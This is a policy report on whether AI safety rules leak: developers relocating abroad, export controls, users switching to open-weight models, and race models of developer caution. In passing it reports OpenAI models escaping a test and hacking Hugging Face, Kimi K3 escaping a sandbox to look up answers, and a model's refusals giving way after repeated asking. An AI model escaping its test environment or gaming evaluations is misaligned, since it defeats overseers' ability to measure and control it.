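A developer that wanted to take its chips abroad would need the US government's cooperation. Moving advanced chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, and the president can tighten export controls without asking Congress. The president can also declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions with foreigners, which could stop a company from moving its money or selling itself to a foreign buyer.

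Smugglers have evaded the chip controls on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly as many as the American developer xAI had at the time. But the smuggling took years and relied on many buyers hiding what they were doing. A well-known company with thousands of employees couldn't leave in secret, and it would need to keep buying new chips afterwards.

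A developer that moved its headquarters abroad could avoid the need to export chips by renting computers in the United States, but this might not work for long. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend export controls to foreigners who use advanced chips remotely, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Such a law could restrict a developer that had become a foreign company.

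It is less certain that the government would use these powers. The Trump administration has allowed some advanced chip exports and opposes strict state AI laws, so it might sympathise with a developer that complained about California. But American chipmakers profit from chip exports, while the country would gain very little from losing a leading AI company. In June 2026, the government also ordered two Anthropic models offline, which showed that it will act against a frontier developer within days. It would probably block a developer from moving to Abu Dhabi, though it would probably welcome a move from California to Texas.

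### China's limits on leaving

China has stopped a company that tried to leave. Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). That December, Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. China opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. By August, the companies were undoing the deal.

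Manus wasn't a frontier developer, and there is no sign that it moved to avoid a safety rule. But the case shows that a government can still exert power over a company after its headquarters and core staff have left the country.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls that would make such exits harder. They cover 23 AI technologies, some of which companies couldn't export at all. For others they would need a licence. Under the draft, a large model's core technology would need one if it met any of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article:

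- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

China's draft export controls would apply when a company transfers ownership of its technology abroad, licenses it for use there, installs an unpublished model on computers in another country, or comes under foreign control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The draft would therefore do much more to stop developers from leaving China than to limit foreign use of their products.

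It would exempt technology that is already public, including open-weight models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and above the parameter limit, so it would not be exempt. This could give a developer with foreign ambitions a reason to publish its model, which it couldn't undo. New open releases might still need a licence, although the commerce ministry has promised a simpler process for them.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until China adopts final rules, companies must register certain transfers in advance.

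### What could still go abroad

The strongest argument that developers could escape safety rules is that they could build their next data centres abroad, since moving existing ones makes little sense. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued for two years, the largest site would have almost eleven times the capacity of today's largest. Where companies had built their new data centres would then matter much more than where today's American ones are.

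Other countries want that investment. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among those whose AI plans depended on more computing power, and notes that Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry. The American lead is also fragile because new sites there wait for permits and grid connections. A company that built abroad to get electricity sooner could later find it easier to relocate.

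So far, though, new capacity has become more concentrated in the United States. The war in Iran has also made the Gulf a riskier place to build, and Epoch warned in April 2026 that the war could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Running a finished model is easier to relocate than training one. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inference Magazine argues that as AI agents do more of a company's work, more of its "labour" will be able to move between data centres, and that governments will compete for it by relaxing their rules. That could well happen with an accounting firm staffed mostly by AI, but a frontier developer is harder to move because it still needs the largest clusters to train its next model.

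### Selling to a market from outside it

A developer that left California or Europe would still have to follow many of the same rules if it kept its customers there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act even covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output intended for use in the EU, and that its drafters wrote that they wanted to stop companies from getting around the law.

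American states have a similar power over what companies sell to their residents. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in cramped pens, even though most of those farms are in other states. California would probably have a harder time controlling how a company in Texas uses an unreleased model internally, because the company isn't selling anything in California yet. Market-access rules are therefore weakest against risks from internal use.

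A company can avoid a market-access rule only by giving up the market. If Anthropic earned a tenth of its revenue in the EU, leaving would have cost it about $1.7 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Future Society's estimate of the cost of complying for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP was about a thousandth of that.

Companies with few European customers have more reason to leave, because a single fine based on worldwide turnover could exceed what they earn in Europe in a year.

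### One version for the world, or several

Strict rules in one market can change products sold far beyond it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the Brussels effect when a company that has to meet EU rules in Europe meets them everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. Apple did this with its chargers when the EU required USB-C sockets.

A developer will apply one market's strict rules everywhere only if the market is too valuable to leave, the regulator can enforce the rules, and a separate version would be expensive to make. Suppose a developer earns €200 million a year in the EU after paying for compliance. It can use the strict version everywhere, make a separate version for Europe, or leave and lose the €200 million. It will choose whichever costs least.

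| Yearly loss elsewhere from using the strict version | Yearly cost of a separate version | Profit given up by leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30 million | €50 million | €200 million | Strict version everywhere |
| €120 million | €50 million | €200 million | Separate version for Europe |
| €300 million | €250 million | €200 million | Leave Europe |

Safety tests are a good candidate for the Brussels effect. A developer that has tested a model for dangerous abilities and fixed what it found has little reason to sell the faulty version to Americans. A published safety framework is also available to everyone.

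Release dates and features are much easier to vary by region. Google launched Bard later in Europe, and Meta left one feature out of Llama 3.2 there.

Splitting a product this way may protect Europeans' privacy, but it does little to reduce catastrophic risks. Someone in another country could attack a European power grid using a model that isn't available in Europe.

### How companies play governments off against each other

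In *AI regulation* (2025), the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri and two co-authors treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion. Finally, companies can leave the market. A government that expects companies to evade the rule or leave may choose a weaker rule at the start.

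Governments also compete with each other for investment. If they tolerate evasion, companies can choose the country with the easiest rules. If each government insists on its own rules, companies have to make different products for different places and lose economies of scale.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect countries to set their own policies on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data, while cooperating when it benefits them. They think a Brussels effect in AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. They also thought the Trump administration's early orders might encourage companies to move to the United States. That incentive has become less clear since California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws.

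The developer in the example would lose €200 million a year by leaving Europe, so few regulators would believe a threat to leave over a rule that would cost it €20 million. It could more credibly threaten to build its next data centre or research office elsewhere, since that might cost it almost nothing.

Lancieri and colleagues say that companies can pull regulators away from the public interest, "as Mistral has partially done in the EU". Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, argued that strict rules for general-purpose models would hold back European companies. In November of that year, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. The final Act kept binding rules, but it exempts open-weight models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. Ferguson (2023) judged in *AI Wars to Heat up*, a consultancy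 analysis, that the European rules favoured open-source champions such as Mistral.

In February 2024, less than three months after the EU agreed on the main terms, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had understood the case for lighter rules to be about European independence. Mistral later signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Jarroba's *AI Regulation*. The company had won changes to the rules without relocating, and then agreed to follow them.

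Lancieri and colleagues go further and say that technology companies have captured Ireland's privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing the GDPR. That is hard to reconcile with the regulator's record on AI, since it delayed both Google's Bard and Meta's assistant.

### What became of the warnings

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company has since opened several European offices and signed the Code of Practice.

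In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned in an open letter that the EU AI Act could drive innovative companies and investors abroad. Mistral, the best-known European developer, is still based in Paris. It is harder to tell whether the Act led other companies to start elsewhere or not start at all. Europe gets only a small share of new computing capacity, but it already had expensive electricity and less venture capital before the Act existed.

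OpenAI also warned that California's SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. Elon Musk announced the best-known departures of that time in July 2024, when he said SpaceX and X would move their headquarters to Texas. He was objecting to a California law on gender identity in schools, not to SB 1047, which he publicly supported a month later.

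California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco. The law is a mild test of whether safety rules drive developers away, because legislators removed safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Both companies now want a stronger law. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*).

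*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, an emergency power to shut AI systems down, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. California could attach the first three to models sold in the state. The cap may be harder to enforce because it applies to research inside a company, and a developer could move its research to Nevada without an export licence or new investors. To prevent this, California would probably have to make obeying the cap a condition of selling in the state, as it did with its pork rules.

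## Do users switch to less careful developers when careful ones are slowed?

Some users would probably switch if a rule delayed the best models by longer than competitors need to catch up. In late 2026, catching up takes two to seven months on most measures, so the leading developers would still be ahead after a two-week delay but not after a one-year delay. Many customers already use open-weight models, but price and control explain most of that better than safety rules do. A few attackers could matter more, because they can do great damage without affecting market share.

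### Comparing the delay with the lead

Suppose a regulated developer finishes a model on 1 January, and a developer not covered by the rule releases an equivalent one on 1 May. If the rule delays the first model by two weeks, customers still get it three and a half months before the competitor's. If the delay is a year, customers can use the competitor's model for eight months before the regulated one is released.

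Estimates of closed models' real lead vary. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. The average gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It had been available through Moonshot's apps since 23 October, so customers who don't need the weights waited 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind.

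Closed models have a longer lead over open ones on some abilities. Lee and Barry (2026) found that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles new work.

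| Lead without the rule | After a two-week delay | After a three-month delay | After a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out) | 1.5 months ahead | 1 month behind | 10 months behind |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 3.5 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind |
| 6.5 months (cyber skills) | 6 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead | 5.5 months behind |
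| 9 months (private tests) | 8.5 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 3 months behind |

A two-week delay would clearly cause little switching and a one-year delay would cause a lot, but a three-month delay could go either way. The twenty working days of testing that the EU Code recommends would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead, or less if the developer would have tested anyway. Approval under a law like the proposed MONITOR Act could easily take three months if the agency were understaffed.

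Customers may also leave before the lead disappears. A company that pays extra for a model three months ahead of a cheaper alternative might not do so if the lead were only two weeks. Switching would then rise gradually as the delay grew.

Delaying the leading models may slow competitors too, because competitors can't learn from a model, for instance by training on its answers, until it is public. The table leaves this out, so it may exaggerate how quickly competitors would overtake the leaders.

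### Who else does the rule delay?

If a rule delays every developer equally, no developer gains on another. The EU's duties apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but several leading open-weight models used too little training compute to trigger the safety duties automatically. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three Chinese models released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly half the EU threshold. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters and may well exceed the threshold. Even if it does, Europeans could download the weights from a site abroad.

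When a delay affects only one leading developer, its customers can switch to another. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A customer who tires of waiting for OpenAI is likely to find an equally good model at Anthropic or Google, which have to follow the same laws. OpenAI would lose the sale, but the customer wouldn't necessarily be moving to a less careful developer.

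### Is the lead shrinking?

A delay that is harmless now could become a problem if open-weight models keep catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro later that year, it concluded that the gap was broadly unchanged.

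Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models currently lag by about 4.4 months and would catch up in roughly eleven months if both rates continued.

That forecast could easily be wrong because the lag varies widely from one release to the next. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. A legislature that sets a waiting period in days would still be wise to let the regulator shorten it.

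### How many people use open-weight models?

Open-weight models have become a serious alternative for businesses, though nobody can count all their users, because a company can run them privately on its own computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March.

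The comparison exaggerates how far open models have come. The two figures are nearly five months apart, and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Customers may also use many more tokens when each one costs less. The Fireworks total doesn't separate Chinese models from American ones.

Downloads show that customers don't automatically choose the newest Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that in its first month, the model had 10 percent as many downloads from the site Hugging Face as DeepSeek-R1 had in its first month, and less than 5 percent as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's open model therefore had at least twice as many early downloads as DeepSeek's. But one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, so these figures can't be converted into market shares.

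A shortage of computing capacity can also stop users from switching. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing a model's weights eases this limit because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Users would therefore probably switch more slowly to a Chinese model whose weights are not published than to one whose weights are.

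### Price, control and safety rules

Open models are often far cheaper than closed ones, and compliance costs explain almost none of the difference. AISI compared what models cost on hacking tasks that both could solve every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 98% |

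The Future Society estimated compliance costs at €1.4 million per model, about 0.3 percent of a $500 million training programme. If compliance added 0.3 percent to Anthropic's prices, about five cents of the $15.17 would come from compliance. Without the rule, GLM-5.2 would still be roughly $9 cheaper. Even a required safeguard that raised the cost of running the model by 1 percent would add only about 15 cents.

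These advertised prices are for one kind of work, and the gap is smaller elsewhere. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on a general index. A customer with simple tasks may find the open model a very good bargain.

Other users want control. A company can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to its own task, and keep using the same version for years. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves on phones with no signal. A faster release from OpenAI wouldn't have met either need.

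Safety measures could still push some customers away. If a closed model keeps refusing a security researcher's requests, the researcher has good reason to try a model that won't. But the leading developers had such safeguards before the current laws, so only the extra refusals a law causes should count against that law.

The timing also suggests that delays had little to do with the growth of open models. GovAI found no late or withheld releases in Europe in the first five months of 2026, and no American safety law is known to have delayed a model. The US government's order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June is a more plausible cause of switching, since nobody can withdraw a model that customers have already downloaded. Cloutier and colleagues describe the two months to late August as a breakout period for open models, but they credit better models and much lower prices. Nobody appears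 to have measured whether the order contributed.

To measure the effect of a safety rule, researchers would need a model whose release the rule delayed in one country but not in a similar one. They could then compare how quickly customers in each country took up other models, and count how many came back once the delayed model arrived. Until someone does this, the leakage rate for frontier AI safety rules will remain unknown.

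### How careful are the alternatives?

Open-weight models generally offer less protection against deliberate misuse. A closed developer can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often reverse that training.

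Government tests have found the remaining safeguards weak. When AISI asked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to carry out attacks in simulated networks and other exercises, refusals barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally declined a task but complied after the testers asked a few more times. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

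The tests can't show how much better the closed models' safeguards are, because the evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Criminals who use the public versions face filters that the testers didn't, but the joint assessment doesn't measure how many attacks those filters stop.

Weak safeguards mattered less while the open models were less capable. An attacker who switched to Kimi K3 in the month of the joint assessment would have been refused less often but would have had a considerably less useful model. In that assessment, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to run its own code through any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best models succeeded with about 20.

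Developers' other safety practices don't divide neatly by country or type of release. OpenAI, Google and Amazon publish open-weight models and also sell closed ones. Alibaba doesn't release the weights of its strongest Qwen models, so it can monitor how customers use them. Both American and Chinese models have misbehaved in tests. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look up the answers online, and that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face.

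### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version that had kept the material, according to Constantin.

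Moonshot gave up a competitive advantage by taking this precaution. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten it if Moonshot had left the material in. The American state laws wouldn't have required the precaution, because they let developers choose their own safeguards. Moonshot's choice is good evidence against assuming that foreign or open-weight developers are careless.

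Removing the material also suits an open model better than teaching it to refuse, since users can't restore the missing knowledge just by rewording a request. They could train the model on hacking material themselves, but that takes skill and money.

Even so, the released model is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. AISI tested the new model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matched a closed model that Anthropic introduced in June, and did so without refusing. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot was more careful than it had to be, but a criminal who switches to its model today gets a more capable and less supervised tool than any open model offered in the summer.

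### Why a few attackers matter more than market share

A single determined attacker doesn't need much money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model found the flaws by analyzing security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. More than 200 million people use Firefox, so such an attack could affect far more people than ever use GLM 5.3.

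Average market share can therefore hide the switching that matters most. In an invented example, regulated developers have a million users, including 100 attackers who each attempt ten attacks a year. The developers block half of the attempts, so 500 succeed. A new rule makes the developers block 90 percent, and some attackers move to an open model that blocks nothing.

| Attackers who move | Successful attacks if the open model is equally capable | Successful attacks if half its attempts fail |
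|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 280 | 180 |
| 50 | 550 | 300 |
| 80 | 820 | 420 |

If the open model is equally capable, the rule increases the number of successful attacks once 45 attackers move. Those 45 are less than 0.005 percent of the developers' users, too few for a survey of market share to detect. If the open model is weak enough that half of its attacks fail, the rule reduces the total unless every attacker moves. The closed models' lead therefore limits the harm from leakage, and the rule becomes riskier as that lead shrinks.

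The damage also depends on how well potential victims have prepared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, writes that the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize" with October's wave of serious software vulnerabilities, and also sees the strain on the teams responding to them as a sign that the system was working.

Those teams need time, and AISI sees the lag of open models as time to prepare. If open models take four months to match a new closed model's hacking ability, defenders with access to the closed model have four months to use it to find and fix flaws. A rule that delayed everyone's access by three months could leave them only one month. They would keep all four months if the rule let hospitals, banks and software companies use the model during the testing period, as Anthropic did when it shared Mythos with selected organisations.

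## Does one developer's or country's caution make its rivals less careful?

One developer's caution probably doesn't make its rivals less careful, but it may not slow them down much either. In a November 2026 economic model, rivals slow down somewhat when one developer almost stops its research. In an experiment, people were more likely to take a risk after their opponent had taken one. Neither result comes from real AI companies, whose behavior in 2026 has several possible explanations.

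### Why developers might skip precautions in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first modelled this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so a team that skips some of them is more likely to win.

Suppose two equally skilled teams each want to finish first without causing a disaster. If both take every precaution, each succeeds half the time. If one team skips a few, it finishes first 80 percent of the time, but its AI then causes a disaster one time in ten. That team now succeeds 72 percent of the time and the careful team only 20 percent. If the careful team then skips the same precautions, each team succeeds 45 percent of the time. Both are worse off than when they started, and the chance of a disaster has risen from zero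 to 10 percent.

In this example, each team does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. One team's restraint would therefore not change its rival's behaviour, and would only make the careful team more likely to lose. Real rivals might respond, though, either by slowing down because they feel less pressure or by hurrying because they now have a better chance of winning.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivals would respond if a catastrophe would ruin every developer but only one could win the market. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. Each uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and the remainder to serve customers.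 At full speed, a developer uses half its computing power for capability research and gets through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Going slower is safer in the model because researchers learn more about safety before AI reaches its most dangerous stage.

A developer has two reasons to hurry. Hurrying brings its profits sooner, and each month saved is worth 0.25 percent of its expected payoff. It also improves the developer's chance of winning market leadership. When all three developers are level, each has a one in three chance, while a developer a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance. Starting from a tie, the first month's lead is worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff.

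The reason to slow down is that a catastrophe would wipe out all three developers. But a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the danger. It loses 2.75 percent in total from a month's delay, so delaying is worthwhile only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 8.3 percent, for example from 25 to 27 percent. If a common rule bound every developer at once, none would lose ground to a rival, and the developers would gain as a group from any month's delay that raised the chance by more than 0.25 percent.

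### When one of three developers slows down

In Gan's model, one developer's restraint makes its rivals slow down a little, but reduces the risk much less than a common rule would:

| Share of computing power spent on capability research after slowing down | Rivals' share if only one developer slows down | Chance of catastrophe if only one slows down | Chance of catastrophe if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
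| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The last row is close to a complete halt. Gan calculates that a share of 0.06 percent would give the three developers the highest combined payoff. If all three adopted it, the 18-month period would last 69 months. A common rule that delayed everyone by no more than a year would reduce the risk to 47 percent, which is still lower than if only one developer nearly halted.

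When one developer slows down, its rivals' reaction accounts for little of the improvement. Under the model's formula, the risk would be about 61 percent if the other two stayed at 50 percent, and it falls to 57 percent because they slow down too. They slow down because each now has about an even chance of the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. Another month's lead also adds slightly less to their expected payoff, about 2.3 percent instead of 2.5.

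With a smaller prize, rivals could speed up instead. Suppose one of three developers slows down slightly. The other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumed it was worth exactly three times that amount, so the rivals don't react to a very small slowdown. With four developers, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what each would keep, so they are more likely to speed up when there are more developers.

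The 75 percent risk is an assumption Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and also tests 25 percent. With a 25 percent risk, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, so racing adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. If one developer slowed to the common pace and its rivals didn't react, the risk would fall from 25 percent to between 18 and 19 percent.

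In the model, developers wouldn't settle on spending half their computing power on research if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 11.8 percent, however much an early lead improved their chance of the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume that developers go at full speed, so the researchers might give a higher figure for that case.

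Gan's model also leaves out the money developers earn from customers along the way, and it requires each developer to choose one research share and keep it. A real company could slow down for three months, see what its competitors did, and change its mind. The model is therefore more useful for comparing the effects of one developer's restraint with those of a common rule than for predicting how large either effect would be.

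### Safety audits without a speed limit

Gan holds each developer's safety effort fixed in these comparisons, so they can't show whether rivals would weaken their safeguards. A separate calculation raises the share of computing power that all three developers spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent. The risk falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because developers respond by racing faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research and leaving none for customers. No real company could afford that, so real developers would probably respond less strongly.

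More productive safety research has a similar effect. If researchers learned 25 percent more from the same effort and developers kept their original speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the developers would speed up, which would raise the risk to 66 percent and undo about a quarter of the safety gain.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to put four layers of control in place:

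- Internal controls that monitor its models' alignment and their capabilities in areas such as hacking and biological threats.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The Accord is one page long and has no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning these steps into law later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The part about hiring outside auditors is harder to ignore because the government has set a 31 December deadline for it.

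The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory wouldn't change that.

The audits could still make AI safer. For example, an auditor might find that a model hides its mistakes, and the company might delay the launch to fix the problem. Gan's model doesn't measure how well audits work. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a developer may not know how careful its rivals are.

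Companies could try to agree on a slower pace themselves, but competition law may prevent this. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A company could also secretly break such an agreement and gain a lead. A law would avoid the antitrust problem, but enforcing it would still require inspectors who can see what happens inside a company. Governor Newsom's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would be closer to a common rule than the Accord is, at least for the developers California can regulate.

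Gan found that developers would also slow to the common pace if they all immediately published everything they learned about making models more capable, because nobody could get ahead. Today's open-weight releases fall far short of this, because companies publish their models after a delay and keep some research private. Full publication would also help foreign competitors, an effect that Gan's model leaves out.

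### How people behaved in a race experiment

People in a simple race experiment responded to their rival's caution. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied the race.

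The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30 percent chance. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending with each additional round, so nobody knew when it would end.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han expected that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players in the 60 and 90 percent groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

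The clearest other pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 1.9. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen Safe.

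Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful. The paper takes its title from this finding, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This pattern was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

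If companies behaved like these players, one developer's caution would make its rivals more careful. But the careful developer would fall behind, and might then take more risks itself. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

The game also differs from AI development in two important ways. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Players also learned their opponent's choice after every round, but a company can cut its safety testing without telling anyone, and its rivals can't copy caution or carelessness they don't know about.

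In a simulation of the same game, always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. When it was 90 percent, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then respond to the opponent's last move. This suggests that making carelessness more expensive for the company responsible, for instance through lawsuits, could encourage everyone to start carefully. But participants hardly reacted to the difference between 60 and 90 percent, so their choices give that idea little support.

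### Permission to weaken safeguards when a rival does

OpenAI's safety policy says what the company may do if a rival is less careful. The Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards OpenAI's models need. In April 2025, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for doing so. OpenAI must:

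- confirm that the risk has really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

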